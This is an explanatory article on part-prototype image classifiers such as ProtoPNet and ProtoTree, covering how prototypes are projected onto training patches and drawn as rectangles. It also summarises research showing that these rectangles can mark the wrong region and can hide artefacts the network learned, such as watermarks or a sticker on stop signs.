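# Showing prototypes as rectangular image patches: how it works, why it misleads and how it invites confirmation bias

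## How an image classifier explains itself with prototypes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as species of bird. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and reading those numbers does not reveal why a photograph received its label. Part-prototype networks are meant to make decisions that people can follow. Such a network learns prototypes, which are reference vectors (lists of numbers), and bases its decision on how strongly parts of a new image match them. Viewers can't interpret a list of numbers, so the designers show each prototype as a rectangle cut from a training photograph. The viewer sees a piece of the new image next to a piece of a training image and takes the resemblance between them as the explanation for the label.

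*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach with ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Its main example is telling apart 200 bird species.

### From pixels to a grid of vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. ProtoPNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes them through the layers of a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters, which are blocks of weights, over the grid it receives. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern matches the filter. Filters in early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers build on their output, so a filter deep in the network may respond to a striped wing or a round eye. The filters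 are learned during training rather than designed by hand, and Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, calls the result "a hierarchy of feature extractors".

As the image moves through the layers, the grid gets coarser and the list of numbers at each position usually gets longer. ProtoPNet's last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position, depending on the version. This grid is called the feature map, and the vector at each of its 49 positions is called a latent patch. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the vector in the top left corner corresponds to the top left of the picture. Dividing the image evenly would give each position a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but pixels outside that square also influence the vector.

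Latent space is the space in which these vectors lie. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 128 fix a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances in it work as usual. It is called "latent" because its coordinates are internal to the network, and no coordinate has to stand for anything with a name, such as the length of a beak. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, that other papers call the same thing an embedding space or a feature space.

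ProtoPNet measures how far apart two vectors are by their squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. For example, using three numbers instead of 128, the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) are close, with a squared distance of 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. The vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) are far apart, with a squared distance of 0.64 + 0.64 + 0 = 1.28. A small distance means that the filters gave nearly the same response in two places, which a person may or may not find alike.

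### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

A prototype in ProtoPNet has the same length as a latent patch, so the network can measure the distance between the two. Given a photograph and one prototype, it computes the squared distance d² from the prototype to each of the 49 latent patches and turns every distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A large distance gives a score near zero, and the score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. In the three-number example, the squared distance of 0.05 gives a score of about 3.0, and 1.28 gives about 0.6. The 49 scores form a similarity map, and ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value. This value measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the image, but not where. A bird with two well-matched wings scores no higher than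 a bird with one.

Each species has 10 prototypes, and every photograph is scored against all 2,000. A final layer computes a total for each species as a weighted sum of these scores. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between that prototype and every other species. A last round of training pushes the weights to other species towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the network to identify a species mainly by ruling out others. Each species' total then comes mostly from its own 10 prototypes.

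In one worked example from Chen and colleagues, the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype of that species, shown as a woodpecker's head, best matches the head of the bird in the photograph, with a score of 6.499. Another, shown as a wing, best matches the wing, with a score of 4.392. The network adds up the weighted scores of all the species' prototypes and does the same for the other 199 species. The red-bellied woodpecker has the highest total. Prototypes of similar species also contribute to their own species' totals. In the diagram that introduces the network, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of the correct species and 1.447 on a head prototype of the similar Brewer's sparrow.

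Nobody tells the network what a head or a wing is; the only labels it receives are the names of the species. Training adjusts the filters and the prototypes together, and it tries to reduce a sum of three quantities:

- the classification error;
- a cluster cost, which is small when every training photograph has some latent patch close to a prototype of its own species;
- a separation cost, which falls as latent patches move away from the prototypes of other species.

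If many prototypes end up on heads and wings, it is because they help to tell species apart. A further step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its species. The designers can justify showing a photograph only because of this step.

Later networks change parts of this design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists several that measure the angle between two vectors (cosine similarity) instead of their distance, and several in which a prototype is a Gaussian cloud of points instead of a single point. ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020), arranges the same comparison as a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and an image goes one way if it contains a close match and the other way if it does not.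 For the 200 bird species, the tree needs about 200 prototypes, and a single decision passes through about eight of them.

### Why its designers called it transparent

Most explanations of neural networks come from a separate method applied after training. For an image classifier, this method can produce a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel matters to a chosen output. The classifier does not use the heatmap, so the heatmap can misrepresent how the classifier works. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that such maps lack faithfulness, meaning that they do not show what the model used.

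Chen and colleagues claimed that ProtoPNet has a "transparent reasoning process" because it computes its decision from the similarity scores. The match at the head contributes its score times its weight to the woodpecker's total, so nobody has to estimate that contribution afterwards. They also claimed to offer something that a heatmap cannot. A heatmap only marks a region, as do the attention maps that some networks produce as part of their own computation. A prototype also shows that the region counts because it resembles a region of a known bird.

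This argument holds for only some of the steps from image to prediction. *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear sum, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the design, but the third depends on what training happened to produce, and no design guarantees it. The model also still turns pixels into latent patches through the same deep stack of filters as any other classifier. Le and colleagues state that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier, and that displaying prototypes does not guarantee that they faithfully explain the prediction.

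Even at the start, adding prototypes lowered accuracy only modestly. ProtoPNet classified between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the convolutional network it was built on. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and in two of six cases it was higher. The gap on bird photographs has since closed. OPAL, a network by Carretero and colleagues that fixes its prototypes in advance instead of learning them, classifies 85.6 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent for an ordinary network of the same type.

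### The birds and the cars

Two collections of photographs recur throughout this work. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes one of them, CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species gathered from Flickr. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some of the species apart, including many of the sparrows. The paper's baseline classified 10.3 per cent of the uncropped images correctly in 2011. Explanation by parts suits this task because two species may differ only in a stripe on the head.

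The collection also records the positions of 15 body parts in each image and the presence or absence of 312 visual attributes, such as the colour of the belly. ProtoPNet does not use these records in training, but researchers can use them afterwards to check whether a prototype that seems to represent a wing actually matches wings. Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, the much larger collection on which networks such as ProtoPNet are first trained. The network may therefore have already seen some of the test photographs, so its accuracy figures call for caution.

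The car images come from *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, for which Krause, Stark and colleagues collected 16,185 images of 197 types of car. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both use a version with 196 types, called Stanford Cars. ProtoPNet's accuracy on this dataset, too, is within 3 percentage points of the corresponding ordinary network's.

### How widely people use it, and what goes wrong

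The approach is well established among researchers. Carretero and colleagues call ProtoPNet and its successors the dominant paradigm among classifiers that are interpretable by design. Elhadri and colleagues found 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and examined 53 from leading conferences and journals, 42 of them about images. However, they describe the models as not yet widely adopted in practice and often secondary to black boxes, and the number of papers in their sample fell after 2023. They suspect that their search method explains some of the fall, but they also consider it possible that the difficulty of the open problems has stalled the field.

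Medical imaging shows the opposite trend. Le and colleagues counted 42 studies with prototypes in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 129 in 2025, though their count covers every kind of prototype, including many that are never displayed. Of the 101 studies they analysed closely, 26 use parts or whole cases to explain predictions, and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Carloni reports that ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses agreed with a radiologist's viewpoint. This suggests that the explanations are plausible, but a radiologist can also agree with a display that misrepresents what the network used.

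Most of the weaknesses that affect the display are in the prototypes themselves. A network may learn too many prototypes, or several near-duplicates. Some prototypes represent background. Nauta and colleagues found a decision tree that used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. Viewers cannot tell from a match whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and the region displayed may not be the one that produced the score. Elhadri and colleagues observe that a rectangle includes several visual concepts, which leaves viewers unsure what it highlights and risks confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes.

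Their other complaints are that training runs in several stages with many settings to tune, and that two runs on the same data can yield different prototypes. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, and they seldom ask experts to judge one on a real task because such studies are expensive. Researchers have done little testing beyond fine-grained recognition with a single label per image.

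Several of these problems affect how viewers read the rectangle, the part of the explanation they can take in at a glance. ProtoPNet's arithmetic shows only that a latent patch of the new image lies close to a latent patch of a training image, and that this closeness added a known amount to the total score for woodpecker. But someone who sees one woodpecker's head beside another will probably conclude that the network recognised the head, perhaps by its red crown.

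## From a prototype vector to a rectangle on a photograph

A prototype begins training as a list of numbers that is not linked to any photograph. To display it as, say, a woodpecker's head, ProtoPNet first trains it and replaces it with a latent patch from a training photograph. It then computes a similarity map for that photograph, stretches the map to the photograph's full size and cuts a rectangle around the highest values. The stretching and cutting do not affect the prediction. *This looks more like that* (2021), a critique of the display, describes this step as decoupled from the rest of the training, so training cannot correct a rectangle that lands in the wrong place.

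### How training places the prototypes

The cluster cost and the separation cost both depend on smallest distances. For each training photograph, ProtoPNet compares the 49 latent patches with the 10 prototypes of the photograph's own species and keeps the smallest of the 490 squared distances. The cluster cost is the average of these minima over all training photographs. The separation cost uses the 1,990 prototypes of the other species in the same way, but with a minus sign. Training then minimises this sum:

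classification error + 0.8 × cluster cost + 0.08 × separation cost

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) reports these two weights as ProtoPNet's own. Suppose a photograph's squared distance to the nearest prototype of its own species is 0.02, and its squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other species is 0.3. The photograph then contributes 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.3 = −0.008 to the last two terms.

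Training can lower the sum by moving the prototypes or by changing the filters so that the same photograph produces different latent patches. One close pair is enough for a low cluster cost, so the other nine prototypes of the species can lie far from everything in the photograph. Researchers still use both costs, for example in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026).

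### Projection

A trained prototype usually lies near some latent patches without being equal to any of them, so no part of a photograph corresponds to it exactly. An earlier prototype network dealt with this by adding a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images. Projection removes the need for this decoder, which Chen and colleagues report failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

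To project a prototype, ProtoPNet passes all the training photographs of the prototype's species through the filters and measures the distance from the prototype to every latent patch. It then replaces the prototype with the nearest patch.

The bird collection has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. Each photograph has a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, so projection compares each prototype with roughly 1,500 patches from its species, not counting altered copies of the photographs. In an example with three numbers, a prototype at (0.85, 0.15, 0.45) might have its nearest latent patch at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.0075. Projection moves the prototype to exactly (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), which is the latent patch at one grid position in one photograph.

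ProtoPNet projects its prototypes every tenth pass through the training data and continues training in between. ProtoTree projects them once, at the end. Nauta and colleagues could wait until then because their prototypes were already very close to latent patches, at an average distance of 0.0020 for birds and 0.0005 for cars. Accuracy on birds stayed at 82.2 per cent after projection.

In other networks, projection lowers accuracy. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which introduces a network that bases its decision on a single prototype, reports that both this network and ProtoPNet classified more accurately without projection. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that several related networks omit the step for this reason. Without projection, no training patch exactly matches the prototype.

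### What the projection theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much projection can change a prediction. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before projection and a its position afterwards, and let z be the image's latent patch nearest to b. The theorem assumes that:

- z is still the image's nearest latent patch after the prototype has moved to a;
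- the move from b to a is short compared with the distance from b to z, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how short;
- for prototypes of the correct species, z lies within √(1 − δ) of b;
- every species has the same number of prototypes, m;
- the final layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for every other.

Under these conditions, the total for the correct species falls by at most Δmax, and the total for any other species rises by at most Δmax, where

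Δmax = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the two highest totals are at least 2Δmax apart, the prediction stays the same.

With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by up to 22 per cent of its distance to z, and a prototype of another species by slightly less than 18 per cent. ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes per species, so Δmax is 10 × log 2.25, or about 8.1, and the winning species needs a lead of 16.2. No choice of δ brings the required lead below 13.9, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2. By comparison, the red-bellied woodpecker's head and wing scores add up to less than 11. The theorem therefore covers only predictions with a wide lead, though projection may leave many others unchanged too.

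The last assumption is also only approximate, because ProtoPNet has not yet pushed the weights to other species towards zero when it first projects its prototypes.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only distances and totals, so it applies equally to a prototype that lands on a wing and one that lands on a twig behind the bird. High accuracy after projection does not show that the pictures are meaningful either. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with latent patches from photographs of cars, and their best version still classified 85.7 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent with bird patches.

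### From 49 scores to 50,176 pixels

To draw a projected prototype, ProtoPNet passes its source photograph through the network again and computes the similarity map. Each score is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where log is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.0001, two distances work out as follows:

- d² = 0.02 gives log(1.02 / 0.0201) = log 50.7, or about 3.9;
- d² = 0.3 gives log(1.3 / 0.3001) = log 4.33, or about 1.5.

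These are close to the clay-coloured sparrow's scores on the two head prototypes. The highest possible score, at a distance of zero, is log 10,000, or about 9.2. A projected prototype always reaches this score on its own source photograph, because it is a copy of one of that photograph's latent patches. The perfect match is therefore no evidence that the prototype represents anything recognisable.

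ProtoPNet upsamples the map of 7 by 7 scores to match the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels. It uses bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the known scores and reads off a value for every pixel. The 49 scores, one for every 1,024 pixels, determine all 50,176 resulting values. The result looks like a detailed heatmap when drawn over the photograph in colour, fading gently from the bird's eye to its neck. Li and colleagues warn that any such gradient is probably an artefact of the upscaling. Carmichael and colleagues add that the smoothness leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated each pixel's contribution.

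Upsampling also assumes that each score belongs to the matching part of the photograph. The score in the top right corner of the grid goes to the top right corner of the picture, whatever the filters did in between. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this assumption can easily fail. Suppose someone swapped the rows and columns of the feature map just before the comparison with the prototypes. Only the highest score for each prototype counts, so every total and prediction would stay the same, but the heatmap would mark the bottom left of the picture when the head is in the top right.

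Real networks contain no such swap, and their grids keep some of the photograph's layout, but nothing in the upsampling checks how much. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) calls this assumption a key disadvantage of the method and uses a different method for its own pictures. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least four later networks (ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet) inherited ProtoPNet's code, including the upsampling.

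### Cutting out the rectangle

ProtoPNet next draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 per cent of pixels by upsampled value (those at or above the 95th percentile). In a prototype's source photograph, the part inside the rectangle is the prototype patch. The same procedure marks the matching region in a new photograph.

The threshold determines how many pixels are highlighted, but not how large the rectangle is. The top 5 per cent of 50,176 pixels is about 2,500 pixels. If they form one compact block, they fit into a square of about 50 by 50 pixels, and nearly everything the viewer sees in it is strongly activated. Even this square is larger than the grid position that produced the score, which covers 1,024 pixels.

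Now suppose that the same number of pixels forms two blocks of 35 by 35, with the second 100 pixels to the right of the first and 100 pixels below it. This is a distance of about three grid positions in each direction, and it could happen if a bird shows both wings. The smallest rectangle around both blocks measures 135 by 135:

| | One block | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activated pixels | 2,500 | 2,450 |
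| Rectangle | 50 by 50 | 135 by 135 |
| Pixels in the rectangle | 2,500 | 18,225 |
| Share strongly activated | 100% | 13% |
| Share of the photograph | 5% | 36% |

In the second case, the viewer sees more than a third of the photograph, including most of the bird's body, and cannot tell from the rectangle that the activation lies in two opposite corners. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) stress in *Keep the Faith* that each prototype's score comes from exactly one latent patch, so only one of the two blocks affected the prediction. The other block still makes the rectangle seven times as large. Carmichael and colleagues warn that when several of the highest scores are close, the rectangle can land on "wildly inaccurate parts of the image".

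A percentile also compares pixels only within one map, so every map has a top 5 per cent. Dividing all the scores in a map by ten would not move the rectangle. A photograph in which nothing resembles the prototype therefore gets as neat a rectangle as a photograph with an excellent match.

Even a network that has learned almost nothing would get a full set of prototype patches from projection and cropping. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), for example, a ProtoPNet tested on chest X-rays scored 0.502 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the similarity score reveals a weak match, if the display includes it. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe explanations that show a pair of patches only when the score passes a minimum. This removes weak matches but does not improve the placement of the remaining rectangles.

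The figure of 95 per cent does not follow from the network either. Wolf and colleagues call it a heuristic choice and object that it hides pixels that also contributed. For mammograms, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) sets the threshold for ProtoPNet at the 99.9th percentile when explaining single predictions. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that would leave about 50 pixels, or a square of about 7 by 7. The same study uses a fixed square of 130 by 130 pixels to show what a prototype represents across many images. A viewer could see a small spot or a large area of tissue for the same prototype, depending on a setting that has no effect on the diagnosis.

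### ProtoTree keeps a single position

ProtoTree computes similarity as exp(−d), where d is the ordinary distance instead of its square, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The two squared distances from the earlier example, 0.02 and 0.3, give similarities of 0.87 and 0.58. In one version of the tree, an image takes the "present" branch whenever the similarity exceeds 0.5, so both would count as matches.

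ProtoTree also draws the picture differently, keeping only the highest of the 49 similarities and setting the other 48 to zero before upsampling. Interpolation then produces a single bump with a compact rectangle around it. In the example with two wings, ProtoTree would show one wing and leave out the body between them. This rectangle reflects the decision better than ProtoPNet's does, because the tree also uses only the nearest latent patch to decide.

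Two of the weaknesses remain. Some position always has the highest similarity, even if that similarity is low, so a rectangle can still appear where nothing matches well. The method also places the bump by the same proportional rule, which is correct only if the latent patch depends mainly on the pixels at the corresponding place in the photograph.

### Whether the training patch is a faithful picture

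Chen and colleagues write that the training patch behind a prototype "naturally and faithfully becomes the prototype's visualization". Nauta and colleagues also call the pictures in their tree faithful, because the tree makes its decisions with the same latent patch that it displays. In later work, *MedicalPatchNet* says projection makes the explanations "visually meaningful", and *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) calls projected prototypes "visually verifiable exemplars".

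The claim is correct about the vector, because after projection the prototype and the latent patch are the same list of numbers. The network compares new images with that list. However, projection does not identify which pixels produced the latent patch.

Wolf and colleagues show the gap between a prototype's vector and its picture with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a 3 by 3 grid of pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. It has two layers, and the filter in each copies the value diagonally above and to the left of its own position. The first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer, which is applied only at every other position, moves it to the bottom right of a 2 by 2 output. Upsampling this output highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect. A prototype projected onto the bottom right position of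 the output would match the vector there exactly, but its picture would show the wrong corner.

The example is artificial, since trained filters rarely all shift the image in the same direction, but it proves that the position of a latent patch is not enough to determine which pixels matter. In a deep network, one latent patch can depend on most or all of the photograph.

Chen and colleagues reason that the part of the photograph that corresponds to a prototype should be the part where the prototype responds most strongly. This is a good reason for choosing one of the 49 grid positions, although that position is already known after projection. It does not justify the step from the grid position to a block of pixels. Carmichael and colleagues found no justification for that step in the original paper and note that most papers extending ProtoPNet do not discuss it.

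The choice of photograph can also be nearly arbitrary. Nauta and colleagues projected their prototypes in two ways, onto the nearest latent patch from any species and onto the nearest from species that the tree could still predict at that point. The distances differed by less than 0.0001 on average, and accuracy was 82.2 per cent both times, yet some prototypes received a different photograph. Nauta and colleagues remark that a person might find one of the two photographs more similar to the bird in question, although the tree works almost equally well with either.

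## Why the rectangle can mark the wrong region

When a prototype is drawn, upsampling places each similarity score over the 32 by 32 pixels beneath its grid position. This placement can be wrong because the network doesn't compute each latent patch from those pixels alone. Neighbouring latent patches share most of their pixels, and in many networks every latent patch can depend on the whole photograph.

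### How far a latent patch reaches

The receptive field of a latent patch is all the input pixels that can influence it, and it grows with every layer. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, each output depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer combines 3 by 3 of those outputs, so each of its outputs depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling layer speeds up the growth by merging every block of 2 by 2 positions into one. Neighbouring positions then lie twice as far apart in the photograph, so the next filter spans twice the distance.

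Chen and colleagues built one version of ProtoPNet on VGG19, which has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, each ending in pooling. The receptive field is 6 pixels wide after the first block, then 16, 52, 124 and 268 pixels wide after the next four. The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so the latent patch in the middle of the final grid can depend on every pixel. The latent patch in the top left corner depends on a region of 150 by 150 pixels, because the rest of its receptive field falls outside the photograph, but that region is still 22 times the area that upsampling assigns to the patch.

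VGG19's receptive field covers an average of 70 per cent of the photograph across all 49 positions. Carmichael and colleagues report that this is the lowest of any network in the original ProtoPNet experiments, and that most networks used with ProtoPNet and its successors reach 100 per cent. They ask whether it is fair to present about 5 per cent of the pixels as the part that mattered, and argue that nobody can verify how influence is distributed within a receptive field.

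The receptive field only limits which pixels can influence the latent patch, though, and some pixels inside it may have a negligible influence. Pixels near the middle usually have more influence because more paths through the filters start from them. Upsampling could therefore be roughly right even when the receptive field covers the whole image. To check, researchers need a way to trace a score back through the filters and a way to test the result.

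### Tracing a score back to the pixels

A saliency map usually explains the total score for a class, but it can also explain the similarity score of one prototype at one grid position. Xu-Darme and colleagues used two saliency methods this way in place of upsampling.

Smoothgrads starts from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the method averages them over several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Xu-Darme and colleagues used 10 copies and multiplied each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's own value.

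Gautam, Höhne and colleagues designed the other method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), for ProtoPNet in *This looks more like that*. It hands the similarity score back through the network one layer at a time:

1. The whole score goes to the grid position that produced it, and the other 48 positions receive nothing.
2. PRP divides the score among the 128 numbers of the latent patch at that position. Each number's share is proportional to 1 / (d² + ε), where d² is now the squared difference between that number and the corresponding number in the prototype. The numbers that agree best receive the most.
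3. In each convolutional layer, every value passes its share down to the values that helped to produce it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a value was the sum of 3, 1 and −1, three quarters of its share goes to the source of the 3, one quarter to the source of the 1 and nothing to the source of the −1.
4. At the bottom, a separate rule, which takes into account the smallest and largest values a pixel can have, distributes the shares over the pixels.

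For example, if the prototype is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the latent patch is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), the second numbers match exactly, so PRP with ε = 0.0001 assigns 99 per cent of the score to the second number. Another reasonable rule would divide the score differently and produce a different picture. Unlike upsampling, PRP uses the network's actual filters, but its picture is still an estimate made after the decision, which is the kind of estimate prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

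PRP also takes more computation. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured its running time at about 1.4 times that of Smoothgrads with 10 copies, and both methods need backward passes through the network, which upsampling does not. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published PRP code works only with ResNet-family networks and is hard to extend.

### Deleting the pixels that a display marks

If a display marks the pixels that produced a score, blacking them out should lower the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked all of a photograph's pixels by importance according to each display. They blacked out the top 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to 2 per cent. After each step, they divided the new score by the original score at the same grid position. An average ratio near 1 means the marked pixels hardly affected the score.

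Two per cent of a photograph is about 1,000 pixels, or roughly one grid square. Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out no more than that because a network can react unpredictably to heavily blackened images, which are unlike anything in its training data.

They tested prototypes on their source photographs and matching patches in new photographs. For ProtoTree, they included only matches that sent the image down the "present" branch. For ProtoPNet, they took the 10 patches most similar to prototypes of the predicted class. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds a baseline that ranks the pixels at random. In each cell of the table, the average ratio for prototypes comes first and the ratio for test patches second:

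| Network and images | Upsampling | Smoothgrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), whole bird photographs | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
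| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Upsampling does worse than both saliency methods in every row. For ProtoTree it is barely better than chance, and blacking out the pixels it marks as most important leaves the score almost unchanged. PRP has the lowest ratios everywhere except for ProtoPNet on VGG19, where the Smoothgrads ratio is slightly lower. In a single example from the supplement, Xu-Darme and colleagues lowered a score to about 15 per cent of its original value by deleting 0.3 per cent of the image, about 150 pixels, in PRP's order. Smoothgrads needed 1 per cent for the same drop, and deleting pixels in upsampling's order had little or no effect.

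For ProtoPNet on cropped bird photographs, upsampling comes much closer to the other methods. These photographs contain little besides the bird, so a misplaced region is still likely to include pixels that matter. The results also vary a lot between prototypes. With ResNet50, the standard deviations are 0.18 for upsampling and 0.14 for PRP, both larger than the difference between the two averages.

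Comparisons between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are less safe, because they turn distances into scores differently. A projected prototype starts at a distance of zero on its source photograph. If the deletion raises the squared distance to 0.02, ProtoPNet's score drops from 9.2 to 3.9, a ratio of 0.43. ProtoTree's similarity drops only from 1 to 0.98 under the squared-distance formula that Xu-Darme and colleagues give for it. This difference probably explains why even random deletion brings ProtoPNet's prototypes down to 0.77.

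Deletion also gives a rough size for the effective receptive field, the part of the photograph that matters in practice. When Xu-Darme and colleagues continued deleting pixels in PRP's order, up to 10 per cent of the image, the average ratio for ProtoPNet prototypes on ResNet50 fell below 0.2 before they had deleted 2 per cent. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet on VGG19, this took about 7 per cent. These networks can use the whole image, as Carmichael and colleagues say, but most of a score can depend on a small part of it. The theoretical receptive field is a poor guide to the size of that part, since VGG19's is smaller than ResNet50's, yet VGG19 needed the larger deletion.

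### Patches that only seem to miss the bird

A rectangle on a branch suggests that the network has learned to recognise branches. To check how often this impression is correct, Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds that come with the CUB-200-2011 photographs. They took the 2 per cent of pixels that each display marks as most important and counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of those pixels lay on the bird. The table gives the share of irrelevant patches, again with prototypes first and test patches second:

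| Network | Upsampling | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), whole photographs | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

With upsampling, more than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its test patches seem to lie off the bird. With PRP, only 0.5 per cent of each do, including just one prototype. In one picture, upsampling shows two tree branches side by side as the reason for a match, while the saliency methods also mark the birds. A viewer who trusted the rectangles would conclude that ProtoTree relies on scenery, which it mostly does not, and might reject it for that reason.

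For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the choice of display changes the result much less because, as in the deletion test, there is little background for a misplaced region to cover. VGG19 also gives far more irrelevant patches than ResNet50 with all three displays, so some of ProtoPNet's prototypes probably do represent background.

The 0.5 per cent figure may be too favourable to ProtoTree. A patch passes if at least one in twenty of its marked pixels lies on the bird, even if the rest lie on leaves. PRP can mark scattered pixels, which pass this test more easily than the compact block from upsampling. Smoothgrads, which also works back through the filters, finds 17 times as many irrelevant prototypes as PRP. Both methods indicate that upsampling greatly exaggerates the problem, but their results differ too much to establish its true size.

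### Learned artefacts that the display hides

The opposite error is more dangerous. A network can learn to rely on something that accompanies a class only in the training data, such as a photographer's watermark, and a coarse display can make this hard to notice. In the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures have a watermark at the bottom. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on this collection. The heatmap for one horse prototype highlighted the lower left corner of a picture, which contained both grass and text, while PRP placed most of the weight on the text.

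To test the display where they knew the answer, they added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images of a traffic sign collection. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100 per cent of test stop signs with the square and 6.5 per cent of those without it, so it had plainly learned the square. None of the 10 heatmaps for stop sign prototypes clearly marked it. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to include part of it, and removing them looked like an obvious repair:

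| | Stop signs with the square | Stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 6.5% |
| Prototypes 6 and 8 removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Final layer then retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Retraining the final layer changes only the weights of the remaining eight prototypes. Accuracy on signs with the square went back up to 88.8 per cent while accuracy on clean signs stayed the same, so those eight must also have carried information about the square.

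In a second network, half of the training stop signs had the square. The heatmaps suggested that prototypes 4 and 9 responded to the square, but removing both left accuracy on signs with the square at 100 per cent. PRP showed that all 10 prototypes responded to the square, some more strongly than others.

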